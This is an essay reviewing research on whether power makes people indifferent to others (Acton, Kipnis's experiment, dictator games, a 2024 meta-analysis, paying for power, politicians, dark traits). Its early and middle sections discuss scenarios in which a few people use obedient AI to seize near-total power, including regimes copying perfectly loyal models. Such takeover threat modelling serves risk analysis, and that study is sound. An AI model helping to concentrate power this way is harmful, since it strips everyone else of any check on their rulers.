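# Self-interest, dominance and concern for others among people who control advanced technology

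## The question, and three explanations of indifference in the powerful

Some people who have power over others look after them, and some treat them as if they did not matter. Historians, psychologists and political scientists have long argued about what makes the difference, mostly using evidence from kings, managers and laboratory volunteers. AI adds a new case. Suppose a few people come to control AI systems that can do nearly all the work humans now do for pay, and can also police streets, guard borders and put down a revolt on command. They would need nobody else's labour and would have little reason to fear a strike or a mutiny. Everyone else would still need food, medicine and somewhere to live, and would have them if the few chose to provide them.

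In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) counts human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of rapid AI progress. He thinks that in the extreme case, almost all power could end up with one country, one company or one person. He also expects that AI could produce enough for everyone to live in a way that today's billionaires would envy. If he is right about both, those in power could provide for everyone while giving up little, and even slight concern for others might be enough to make them do it. The danger would come from people who have no such concern or who want something other than wealth.

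Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as the industrial revolution's. A superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Neither definition specifies whom the AI would serve. An obedient AI does what its controller wants, but an AI with moral values of its own might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. MacAskill writes of AI "aligned with the commands of the dictator", which is a kind of alignment the dictator's subjects would not want. If the AI is obedient, the controller's concern for other people matters a great deal, because the AI adds none of its own.

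### Power, dominance and indifference

Power is control over outcomes that matter to other people, whether or not they agree. For example, a restaurant manager who draws up the weekly rota has some power over the staff. The psychologists Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) define power similarly, as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them.

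Self-interest is the pursuit of one's own benefit, as when the same manager gives herself Christmas week off. A dominance motive is a wish to stand above others or control them for its own sake, apart from any material gain. She acts on it when she moves a waiter's shift at an hour's notice because she likes him to know that she can. Indifference means giving other people's welfare no weight, or too little to change a decision. An indifferent manager puts a single father on nights because his name is next on the list, and doesn't think to ask who will look after his child. Malevolence covers traits such as psychopathy, sadism, extreme narcissism and manipulativeness, which are associated with harming others. A malevolent manager gives him the night shift because she knows he has a child and wants to make his life harder.

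Indifference can be defined more exactly by the weight *w* that a person puts on someone else's welfare, with her own counting as 1. She helps when *w* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the other person and *c* is her own loss from helping. Someone with a *w* of 0.01 will not give up an evening to save a colleague slightly more time, but she will sign a form if her signature saves his life. Abundance pushes *c* towards zero, so even a very small *w* is enough. This does not hold for a person with a dominance motive. If he wants others beneath him, their becoming better off and more independent is itself a loss to him, and cheaper production does not remove it.

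Psychologists also use "dominance" for a way of getting to the top, and contrast it with prestige, which is respect that others give freely. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates both with businessmen. Henry Ford II ran the Ford company through outbursts of temper and public humiliation, and reminded employees who contradicted him that his name was on the building. Warren Buffett became influential because other executives admired his judgement and travelled to Nebraska to hear it. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) traces prestige to the advantages of copying skilled people, whom learners flatter and defer to so that they can stay close and learn more.

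The same person can gain influence through both fear and respect. A teacher who controls marks and punishments may frighten some pupils while others respect her for what she knows. When Cheng and colleagues put strangers into groups to work on a task, members who intimidated the rest and members who earned respect both gained influence, but the group liked only the respected ones. Dominant behaviour of this kind is only indirect evidence of a dominance motive, because a person may bully others to make money without enjoying it.

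### Acton's letter

Arguments about power and character usually start from a sentence that Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote in 1887. Acton had written a critical review of a history of the papacy by Mandell Creighton, a Church of England clergyman, for a journal that Creighton edited. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, Creighton printed the review but complained in private about the charge that he had whitewashed the popes. Acton replied from Cannes on 5 April in a long letter that opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*.

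Creighton wanted historians to judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. Acton wanted them to presume against the powerful, and more strongly the more power a person had, because historians had to hold rulers accountable where the law had not. "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," he wrote. He added that "great men are almost always bad men," even when they have influence without authority, and that authority has a further corrupting effect.

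Acton held both that bad men become great and that greatness makes men worse, and he did not try to separate the two views. His examples could not have separated them either. He mentions a report that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered the destruction of a clan. Many private citizens may have had characters no better than these rulers', but they lacked the opportunity to do such things. Elsewhere in the correspondence, Acton advises historians to base their final judgement of a person on his worst action. Under that rule, people with more opportunities to do harm will tend to be judged more harshly, even if power has not changed them. The letter is therefore better read as advice on how historians should judge rulers than as evidence of what rulers are like.

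### Selection, corruption and dependence

Acton's view combines two explanations. The first is selection, in which people who care less about others are more likely to seek power or to win it. The second is corruption, in which holding power makes a person care less. A third explanation is that the powerful depend on other people's labour, taxes, votes, obedience or good opinion, and treat those people well for as long as they need them. On this account, a kind employer and a callous one may feel the same about their workers but treat them differently because they face different labour markets.

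Following one person through changes of fortune shows where the explanations come apart.

| Explanation | The person gains power | The person loses power | The person stops needing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Cares as little as before | Still cares as little | Concern stays the same |
| Corruption by power | Comes to care less | Recovers some concern, unless the habit has set | Cares less only if independence adds to the power or secures it |
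| Dependence | Treats well those whose support the position requires | Treats people better where the person now needs them more | Treats people worse, unless the person cared about them all along |

The table separates concern from conduct, and the evidence is difficult to interpret largely because researchers mostly see conduct. A man who becomes rude on the day of his promotion may have changed, or he may have been holding back for years. *Ranking Low, Feeling High*, a set of five studies of power in organisations, describes the findings on power and prosocial behaviour (action that benefits others) as contradictory. It mentions one way of reconciling them, which is that power helps people act on the motives they already have. Powerful people who are inclined to help would then help more, and selfish ones would take more. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, also links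 power with the freedom to express oneself. Like the selection account, this amplifier account holds that character comes first, but it allows behaviour to change sharply on promotion. Unlike the corruption account, it predicts that some people will behave better.

The corruption and dependence explanations also overlap more than the table suggests. In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner and colleagues argue that power brings rewards and freedom, which turn people towards what they want and loosen their inhibitions, while a lack of power brings threat, punishment and social constraint, which make people cautious. If powerful people become indifferent because they are free from punishment, then part of what looks like corruption is the end of their dependence on others. An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by giving people power and varying only whether others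 can see and punish what they do with it. If both groups become equally careless of others, that favours corruption.

Anyone deciding what to do about AI needs to know which explanation matters most, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. If selection is the main problem, the priority is who ends up in charge, and MacAskill proposes raising the chance that the politicians and company heads with most influence over superintelligence are responsible and competent. Careful choice helps much less if power corrupts, since the decent person everyone agreed on will no longer be decent after ten years. In that case, it matters more how long and how securely people rule, and AI could increase both. MacAskill points out that a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and go on replacing its AI workforce from that copy, so its supporters would always remain loyal.

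The dependence explanation focuses on what the people in control still need from everyone else. On this point, MacAskill suggests spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Nobody has to know a leader's motives for such measures to work, which is a considerable advantage, but the other parties must keep something worth bargaining for.

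### The dictator game, and how to read an effect size

Experimenters can assign power at random, which Acton could not do, so any difference between people with and without it cannot come from who sought it. To measure concern for others, they often use the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money, say $10, and decides how much to pass to a second player. A purely self-interested dictator keeps all of it. The second player cannot refuse the split or retaliate, so the dictator does not need to give anything to secure cooperation, but may still care what the experimenter thinks.

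How people behave in a dictator game depends partly on the choices they are given. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to reproduce published research, describes a re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014) of a collection of dictator games that Engel had published in 2011. They found Engel's conclusions robust, with one important exception. Engel had found no statistically significant difference when the dictator could take money from the other player as well as give it. Zhang and Ortmann found a significant difference, and one large enough to matter. Rulers nearly always have the option to take, so games without it probably make them seem more generous than they are.

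Researchers report such results as effect sizes, usually *r* or *g*. The correlation *r* measures how closely two quantities go together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. *Ranking Low, Feeling High* cites correlations of .31 and .42 between people's formal rank and how powerful they feel, and calls such figures "moderate at best". Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with the other, here about 10 and 18 per cent. If both quantities follow the usual bell curve, about 60 per cent of the people in the upper half by rank are also in the upper half by feeling when *r* is .31, and 64 per cent when it is .42, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Feeling powerful and being powerful are therefore only loosely connected, which matters when interpreting experiments that work by making people feel powerful.

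The other measure, *g*, compares the averages of two groups:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals around the average, pooled over both groups), and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. In an invented example, ordinary dictators give $3.00 on average, dictators whom the experimenter has first put in charge of something give $2.50, and the standard deviation is $2.50. Then *g* is about 0.2. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2 the groups overlap so much that about 58 per cent of the ordinary dictators give more than the average powerful one, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were identical.

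A small *g* can still matter a good deal when it applies to millions of managers. But if a handful of people will control AI, the rest of the world can learn little from their average. The differences between individuals, which *g* uses only as a unit of measurement, may matter more than the effect of power itself.

### From limited power to nearly unlimited power

Almost everyone researchers have studied held power that somebody else could take back. In Keltner's (2008) model of social power, people with less power grant it to others and constrain its use, according to how far the holder advances the group's interests. A volunteer's authority in the laboratory ends when the session does, and a manager answers to owners. Even dictators, as MacAskill observes, need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can desert them. Political scientists have built selectorate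 theory on this fact. An automated army and civil service that follow orders with total loyalty would let a ruler hold power without such supporters, which few if any of the people studied have ever been able to do.

This could bias the evidence in either direction. Some powerful people may have behaved decently only because they had to in order to stay in office, and would stop once they no longer had to. But some of the cruelty came from fear. A king who kills his cousins because they might replace him has less reason to do so if his soldiers cannot change sides, and some writers go further and claim that secure power would improve the person who held it. The effect of power also may not increase steadily with the amount of power. An experiment that compares no power with a little power for half an hour cannot show whether the effect levels off or grows as power becomes absolute. Absolute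 rulers, and governments funded by oil instead of taxes, are closer to that extreme, but they are few and were not randomly selected.

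## Experiments that give ordinary people power

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis published "Does power corrupt?", an experiment in which 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated company. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes the design and results. Kipnis told half of the students that they could raise or cut workers' pay, transfer them or dismiss them. The other half had the same job but none of these powers, so they could only try to persuade them.

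The supervisors with control made 198 attempts to influence their workers, and relied on persuasion alone in only 32 of these (16 per cent). The supervisors without control always used persuasion because they had nothing else, so this comparison shows little more than that people use the tools they have. Kipnis also asked the supervisors afterwards to rate their workers' ability and value to the company, and to say whether they would rehire or promote them. Those with control gave significantly lower ratings. Only 35 per cent of them said they would like to meet a worker over a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 per cent of those without control.

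One of the other answers suggests why. Supervisors without control were almost three times as likely to put a worker's effort down to the worker's own motivation, while those with control tended to credit something external, such as pay. This mistake is easy to make because a supervisor who offers a raise and then sees output go up can't tell whether the worker would have tried harder anyway. If he assumes that she wouldn't have, he will think less of her, even if he cares about other people as much as before. Kipnis also found that the more often supervisors with control tried to influence a worker, the lower they rated the worker's worth, although they may have intervened more with workers they already thought poorly of.

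The experiment had only 14 students in each group, so 35 and 79 per cent are five people and eleven. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in twenty. Before running his own version, MacLellan wrote to a group of specialists, none of whom knew of a published replication. He recruited only seven students, who supervised imaginary workers by email, and concluded that managers had become reluctant to use power. But he counted only threats, and all four of the students with control over pay offered their workers a raise, as we would expect from Kipnis's work.

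### Approach and inhibition

Kipnis's result concerns one way power might change a person's opinion of others. Keltner and colleagues proposed a much more general mechanism. Their approach and inhibition theory holds that the rewards of power activate a system for going after what one wants, while the threats that come with lacking power activate a system for holding back.

The active system then affects how a person thinks. According to *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), powerful people think quickly and automatically, pay attention to possible gains, and see others as means to their own goals. People without power think more deliberately, look out for danger, and see themselves as means to other people's goals. These differences affect behaviour. For example, a department head might interrupt a meeting as soon as she has an idea, while a trainee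 with the same idea rehearses his sentence and decides to keep quiet.

If power makes people act on their wishes, as the theory says, its effect depends on what they wish for. People often cite the theory to explain why the powerful behave badly, but Zhu and colleagues list it among the theories that predict more prosocial behaviour. They cite a Chinese experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Players who felt powerful cooperated more because they paid more attention to the rewards of cooperating and less to the risk of betrayal.

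At least one careful test has also failed to support the theory's claim that power increases the tendency to approach. In 2009 Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported, from an experiment with 113 people, that two kinds of power, influence over others and freedom from others' influence, both increased this tendency. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated the experiment with 295 people and did not reproduce this result.

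### Perspective and compassion

If powerful people treat others as means, they might also be worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Galinsky and colleagues tested this in 2006 by asking people to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. People who think about how others see them will draw it so that someone facing them can read it, while others will draw it from their own viewpoint, so that it looks backwards to everyone else. Participants whom the experimenters had first made to feel powerful were significantly more likely to draw the E from their own viewpoint.

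The finding became famous, but later attempts to reproduce it have mostly failed. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments with students at many universities, partly to see whether the time of term affected the results. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists their attempt at Galinsky's experiment as a failure. Timing is unlikely to be the reason, because Ebersole and colleagues found that changes in who took part over the semester mostly did not affect whether effects were detected. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) tried again in person and with online participants in the United States and Britain, and only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85 (1 means that power makes no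 difference), with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.55 to 1.33. Power may therefore have a modest effect on perspective-taking in either direction, or none.

Writers on power and compassion usually cite van Kleef and colleagues (2008), who studied how people respond to another person's distress. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* cites their work for the claim that powerful people often ignore even strong norms of compassion because they are less sensitive to social disapproval. But in *Power, Reputation, and Cooperation*, Imada (2022) ran three experiments using standard methods to make people feel powerful, and none made people care less about their reputations. If power does reduce compassion, it probably does so in some other way.

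The best evidence of harm comes from an experiment outside the laboratory, which researchers describe on LSE's blog. They made people feel powerful on some days at their ordinary jobs and not on others. On the powerful days, participants reported behaving more abusively towards their co-workers. Differences in character can't explain this, because the experiment compared each person with themselves, and the co-workers were people they would see again. But participants also reported that others were ruder to them on those days. They may have taken offence more easily or provoked the rudeness, and we can't tell which from their own reports.

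Many of these experiments share a weakness in how they create power. A common method is to have people write for a few minutes about a time when they had power over someone. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) used it in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* to test an earlier claim that feeling powerful improves people's golf. The writing task had little or no effect on their skill (*d* = 0.09, on much the same scale as *g*, with 603 people across several experiments). In the first experiment, independent readers rated the stories about power at 5.43 out of 8 for how much power they showed, compared with 1.25 for ordinary stories. But participants' own ratings of how much in charge they had felt averaged 3.53 out of 5 for those who wrote about power and 3.27 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A second experiment produced a clearer gap.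 Still, people can write convincingly about having had power without feeling powerful, and an experiment that relies on that feeling may then find no effect even if real power has a large one.

### Power as an amplifier

DeCelles and colleagues (2012) asked whether power corrupts people or enables them. They concluded that power can make people more selfish or less, depending on their moral identity, meaning how much being a good person matters to their sense of who they are. This is a version of the amplifier account. *Interpersonal Power* cites their work when it calls the effects of power paradoxical.

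An earlier experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh shows how this might work. As MacLellan describes it, they used a questionnaire to separate students who see relationships as exchanges from students who feel responsible for others' needs. They then let the students divide tasks between themselves and people who were absent. The exchange-minded students gave more of the work to the absent people, while the others took on more of it themselves. Because the two groups behaved in opposite ways, someone who looked only at the average could have concluded that power had no effect.

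Power may also come with a sense of duty. In an experiment by Overbeck and Park, people assigned to play professors remembered more about an exchange of emails than people assigned to play students, possibly because they felt responsible for the outcome. In a single study by Tost and Johnson, people who had actual control over subordinates showed more solidarity with them (*g* = 0.40 in Zhu and colleagues' table), while people who only recalled having power barely differed from the rest (*g* = 0.06). This is the opposite of what one would expect if power corrupted people and recalling it were just a weaker form of having it.

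The findings on gratitude also disagree. Inesi and colleagues found in 2012 that powerful people tended to suspect a selfish motive behind favours, and so felt less grateful and returned fewer of them. *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) reports an experiment with 199 people in which having power increased gratitude compared with lacking it, and gratitude made people more willing to repay help.

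### The 2024 meta-analysis, and who is watching

A meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues combined 106 effects from 48 papers, 25 in Chinese and 23 in English, into one estimate. The 14,871 participants took part in experiments that gave people a temporary sense of power and then measured prosocial behaviour, such as donating, helping, cooperating or forgiving. Seventeen of the papers were theses, which helps because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. A positive effect size (*g*) means that people with power behaved more prosocially than people without it.

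| Condition | Number of effects | *g* | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 106 | −0.08 | −0.26 to 0.11 |
| Others could see the behaviour | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Others could not see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Visibility not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |
| Appeal to the person's own interest | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
| Appeal to others' interest | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |
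| Appeal not specified | 89 | −0.13 | −0.32 to 0.06 |

The overall effect of power on prosocial behaviour is close to zero and not statistically significant. Age, sex, culture, the method of creating power, the type of prosocial behaviour and publication status made no detectable difference. It also made no detectable difference whether researchers watched what people did or asked them what they would do.

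Although the average effect is about zero, the individual results are too scattered to conclude that power hardly ever matters. After allowing for sampling error, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the effects have a variance of 0.15 within studies and 0.30 between them. Together these give a standard deviation of about 0.67, so if the effects follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them lie roughly between −1.4 and 1.2. Some of these set-ups apparently made people with power much meaner than people without it, and others made them much kinder. Part of the spread may come from poor studies, but the amplifier account also predicts it. Zhu and colleagues could not test whether moral identity explains the spread, because most of the papers did not measure it.

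Visibility explains some of this. In one set of experiments, Yao and colleagues (2020) asked people to donate and varied whether the donors' names would become public. When names would be public, people who felt powerful were more willing to donate, and gave more money, than people who did not feel powerful. The reverse was true when names would stay secret. These experiments come close to a test that would distinguish corruption from dependence, and the results give both explanations some support. The powerful people's lower donations in secret look like reduced concern for others, as corruption predicts, because they had no audience to please. In public, the wish to look good more than made up for that reduced concern.

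The subgroups are small, though, and the table of individual effects has errors. In 22 of its 106 rows, the sign of *g* doesn't fit the interval beside it. For example, one row gives −0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14, which would fit +0.88. Zhu and colleagues don't explain these mismatches. Five of the 13 effects for unseen behaviour have the problem, and if the minus signs were wrong, the negative estimate would disappear.

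The minus signs are probably right and the intervals wrong. One of the doubtful rows is for Yao's secret donations, where the text confirms that people with power gave less. The printed signs also fit the published estimate of −0.37. The 13 effects come from six papers, and taking a simple average within each paper and then across the six gives the same figure. Reversing the five doubtful signs gives +0.14. Whoever compiled the table may have added minus signs to the effects and forgotten to change the intervals.

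The result for visible behaviour is based on ten effects from only four papers, all with participants from what Zhu and colleagues class as Eastern cultures. Two of the four, a thesis by Yang Chi and an article by Yang and colleagues, have the same title, group sizes and proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues probably counted the same people twice. These two papers also supply four of the five largest effects. The other six effects still average 0.62 (again a simple average), but they come from only two papers.

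One of those two, by Dong and Bavik, suggests that publicity may matter mainly as a reward. They asked people to volunteer, either in public or in private, with messages that stressed the benefit to others or to the volunteer. Even in private, people with power were far more willing to volunteer than people without it (*g* = 1.18) when the message stressed what they would gain. Five of the ten effects for visible behaviour are also among the 11 for appeals to self-interest, so the meta-analysis can't separate the two. Both would fit the idea that power makes people more responsive to personal gain, including a good reputation.

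How people treat each other also depends on who holds power over whom. In four further experiments, Imada put people into a ranked group and had them play economic games with members above, level with and below them. They worried more about their reputation, and cooperated more, when the other player ranked above them. In another three experiments, people favoured higher-ranking members of their own group over outsiders, but treated lower-ranking members no better than outsiders. These results support the dependence explanation more directly than the donation studies do.

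### Power and status

People can have power without status, the psychologists' term for respect from others. A clerk who can refuse a permit, for example, has power over applicants who may not respect him. Several experiments have varied power and status separately. Kellogg School (2011) reports research in which people whose roles gave them power without status tended to demean others. Cho and Fast (2018), in *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful*, assigned power and status independently to 142 people and found that lacking status reduced helping among those with power but not among those without it. On this evidence, some of the cruelty people blame on power may come from powerful people who feel that others don't respect them.

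Giving status to everyone who has power might make them less willing to help others when doing so could hurt their reputation. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied good deeds that do nothing for a person's standing and may damage it, such as sacrificing one's reputation to prevent harm. In experiments with 824 people in total, those in high-power roles did such things more often than those in high-status roles and, in one experiment, more often than people low in either. People with status have a reputation to lose, and may protect it by keeping quiet. In a sample of 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status took longer to speak up on others' behalf.

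Hadar and colleagues also ran an anonymous dictator game with 150 people. Those who felt more powerful gave more, and those who felt they had more status gave less. The first result conflicts with the meta-analysis's negative estimate for unseen behaviour. The sample was small, and the result is a correlation that could arise because generous people tend to feel powerful. But the interval around the meta-analysis's estimate already includes zero, and this result is a good reason to treat that estimate as unsettled.

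### From half an hour in a laboratory to years in a palace

The supervisors in MacLellan's experiment could at most dock a worker two dollars or dismiss him from a Sudoku puzzle. The workers didn't exist, and three of the seven students openly doubted that they did. Harshness or generosity toward someone you suspect is imaginary isn't good evidence of how much you care about real people.

Because the experimenters assigned power at random, their results count against the idea that a little power quickly makes most ordinary people callous. If it did, the 48 papers should have found a clear average drop in concern for others, and they did not. But power may take longer than an afternoon to corrupt people. A supervisor who wrongly credits his workers' efforts to their pay has made one mistake, whereas a ruler who has paid for loyalty for twenty years may have stopped believing that anyone acts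 well without a bribe or a threat. No experiment has run long enough to check this.

The results on visibility are harder to apply to rulers than they seem. Someone who donates more when her name is public has to live among the people who read the list of donors, and will still care what they think of her. A ruler whom nobody can remove might also enjoy admiration and build hospitals to get it, but he can decide which of his acts become public and punish people who don't praise him. The experiments varied whether others could see what a person did, but never gave anyone control over what others saw or were allowed to say about it.

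Rulers also differ from these volunteers before they take office, because most rulers wanted power and won it in competition with others. Assigning authority at random deliberately removes this selection for ambition and whatever else helps people win. If power amplifies the character a person already has, we can learn little about rulers from the average volunteer.

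## Who wants power and who gets it

Most people who seek power want something that comes with it, such as pay, safety or the chance to change a policy. Someone whose machines already supplied everything would have little reason to keep controlling other people unless they had a dominance motive, a desire for power itself. To find out how common this motive is, researchers need a situation in which people must give something up to get power and gain nothing else from it.

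*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017), a working paper that became a journal article in 2020, used a game to test whether people would pay for power over others. The players were 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University. By default, a player and an anonymous partner each received $12.30. The player could instead pay to decide what the partner got, from nothing to $16.30. The price varied from round to round and went up to $2. Every student made decisions as the player, but half of them had been assigned the partner's role without knowing it.

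Sixty-four per cent of the students paid at least once, and 8 per cent paid every price they were offered. But a student might have paid out of generosity, to give her partner $16.30, or out of spite, to leave him with nothing. Pikulina and Tergiman therefore added a second part in which students chose between fixed results. A student who had paid $1 and given her partner $5, for example, now chose between that same result ($11.30 for her and $5 for him) and $12.30 each. She would choose the same result again if she had cared about it, but would take the extra dollar if she had only enjoyed deciding, since the dollar no longer bought her the right to set his payment.

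In more than half of the cases where students had paid to decide, they took the money back in the second part, especially when they had been harsh. Including rounds in which deciding was free, students reversed 72 per cent of the choices that had left the partner worse off than themselves, but only 23 per cent of those that had given the partner more than they cost the student. Much of the apparent spite therefore seems to have been a desire to be the one who decides.

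Pikulina and Tergiman then classified the 178 students whose choices followed a consistent pattern. About a third had some taste for power. This group included the 27.5 per cent who would pay to decide, giving up $1.08 on average, but would pay nothing for a particular result, and the 4.5 per cent who liked deciding and also cared about the result. Nearly half of the students cared only about their own money. When the students repeated the first part, 84 per cent stayed in the same group.

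The students who paid only for power gave their partners $9.91 on average, less than the partners would have received if nobody had paid. Students who cared about the result gave $16.04. The power-seekers weren't consistently harsh, though. They often gave different amounts in rounds where their own payment was the same, as if they hardly cared what the partner got.

In a separate set of choices, two thirds of the power-seekers refused to give up 40 cents so that someone else would get $5.70 more, which implies that the weight *w* they put on that person's welfare was below about 0.07. The students who cared only about money refused just as often. So the power-seekers showed ordinary selfishness, along with a willingness to spend money to be in charge of somebody.

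Another choice gives more reason to doubt that abundance would make powerful people generous. Students could raise the other person's payment from $6.60 to $12.30 at no cost to themselves, but 31 per cent of the power-seekers declined, as did 20 per cent of the purely self-interested, a difference that could be due to chance. When helping is free, any positive *w* is enough to make someone help, so those who declined may have disliked ending up with less than the other person.

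These students seem to have wanted power over a person. When Pikulina and Tergiman replaced the partner with a charity, only two of 50 consistent students paid for power alone, and when a computer picked the partner's payment at random, only one of 47 did. But the stakes were very low. Only one decision, drawn at random from several dozen, counted towards a student's pay, so offering $2 cost a few cents on average. The partners also never knew who had decided their payment, so the students could not have been enjoying their partners' fear or gratitude. *Allure of Power* (2025) adapts the game to separate the appeal of choosing a distribution, having discretion and receiving recognition, all of which a ruler can have at once.

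The taste for power isn't confined to students, who may differ from the public. Researchers who measured it in general population samples from six countries found that people who had it cared less about equality and viewed authoritarianism more favourably. If such people also seek authority more than others do, as Pikulina and Tergiman expect, they will be overrepresented among the candidates before anyone is elected or promoted.

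### Politicians in close elections

People who like power don't necessarily get it. Comparing politicians with ordinary citizens can't show what kinds of people gain power. If members of parliament are colder than their constituents, the reason could be that colder people are more likely to enter parliament or that power made them colder.

Researchers can isolate the effect of holding office by comparing candidates who narrowly won elections with those who narrowly lost. A rainstorm in one village could reverse a result decided by twelve votes, so across many such contests, the winners and losers should on average have had the same ambition, wealth and character before the count. If the two groups behave differently some years later, office is the likely cause.

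*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark and colleagues, 2016) compared politicians in Zambia who had narrowly won an earlier election with others who had narrowly lost. Both groups played games that measure reciprocity, the habit of treating others as they have treated you. Holding office increased the politicians' reciprocity.

This is evidence that office changes people, although not in the way Acton expected. Enemark and colleagues point out that bribery requires reciprocity, as does ordinary bargaining between legislators. A councillor who has learned to repay favours will look after the trader who paid for his posters and the colleague who voted for his bridge, but this does not help a widow who has nothing to offer him. Office may therefore make politicians more reliable towards the people they depend on without making them care more about anyone, in which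 case they would behave well only as long as the favours continued.

Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers deliberately leaves out selection. Both groups sought office, so the comparison can't show how either differs from people who never run. The results also apply best to politicians in tight races, and a president with no serious opponent may develop different habits.

### Whom voters choose

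*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a laboratory experiment in which players elected representatives to play a game that tests willingness to contribute to a common good. After the first game, the representatives who were re-elected had contributed significantly less than those voted out. After the second, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Players mostly voted for people like themselves. Those who had made selfish pledges gave 71 per cent of their votes to selfish candidates, and those who had made fair pledges gave 79 per cent to fair candidates.

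Voters may have had a good reason to keep a selfish representative, since one who contributes little leaves more for the people he represents. They would then be choosing someone who cares little about outsiders and hoping that he treats his own voters better, which is a reasonable hope as long as they can vote him out.

Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, looked for selection among real politicians. They surveyed 816 Spanish mayors and asked them to toss a coin in private. Mayors who reported heads would receive a personalised report of the results, so a mayor who threw tails and wanted the report could lie. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual mayor had lied, but a fair coin comes up heads half the time, so a large excess of heads must come from lies. For example, if 60 per cent of mayors report heads, about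 10 per cent of all mayors, or one in five of those who threw tails, have lied.

A large proportion of the mayors lied. Members of the two major parties lied more than other mayors, and women lied as often as men. Mayors who reported heads were also more likely to win re-election. Janezic and Gallego suggest that dishonesty might help politicians stay in office.

The link with re-election is fragile. In a re-analysis of 758 mayors, those who had reported heads were 8 percentage points more likely to win re-election, but this count included mayors who hadn't stood again. Among the 627 who had, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant. Liars could still have an advantage, since many mayors who reported heads really threw heads, and including them would hide part of it. Lying to get a survey report also hurts nobody, so it is weak evidence of how a mayor treats people.

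*In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* relates dishonesty to generosity more directly. Participants could gain the power to divide money by reporting false numbers. Those who did so gave less than honest participants in a dictator game, where the other player has to accept the division. They offered more than honest participants in an ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The rules had let less generous people gain power, but the threat of rejection apparently made them act generously. Automated armies and workforces raise a similar worry, because they would remove other people's veto after less generous people had already gained power.

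### Dark traits and promotion

Psychologists have also studied whether people with psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of guilt, are more likely to lead. In a meta-analysis, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders.

Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured how disagreeable students were, meaning how selfish, combative and manipulative, and about fourteen years later measured how much power they had at work. The disagreeable students had gained no more power than the others. Their aggression helped them, but being less generous and helpful to colleagues held them back about as much.

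Still, a weak link between a trait and promotion can matter a great deal at the top of a large organisation, because each round of promotion chooses from the people who got through the last one. In a hypothetical company of a million people, 2 per cent have some dark trait, and there are five promotions between the bottom and the top. At each promotion, one in ten of the people without the trait moves up. The trait doubles a person's odds of promotion, meaning the chance of being promoted divided by the chance of not being promoted. The odds therefore rise from 1/9 to 2/9, which raises the chance of promotion from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

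At every level, the ratio of people with the trait to people without it grows by a factor of 0.182 / 0.10, or about 1.82. After five promotions the ratio is

(0.02 / 0.98) × 1.82⁵ ≈ 0.41

which makes the share of people with the trait 0.41 / 1.41, or about 29 per cent. Of the fourteen or so people at the top, about four have it.

| Promotions so far | Share with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
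| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 5 | 28.9% |

The correlation between having the trait and moving up is only about 0.04 at the first promotion and about 0.10 at the last. A researcher could fairly call these correlations weak, and could easily miss them in a sample of a few hundred people, most of whom will never get near the top.

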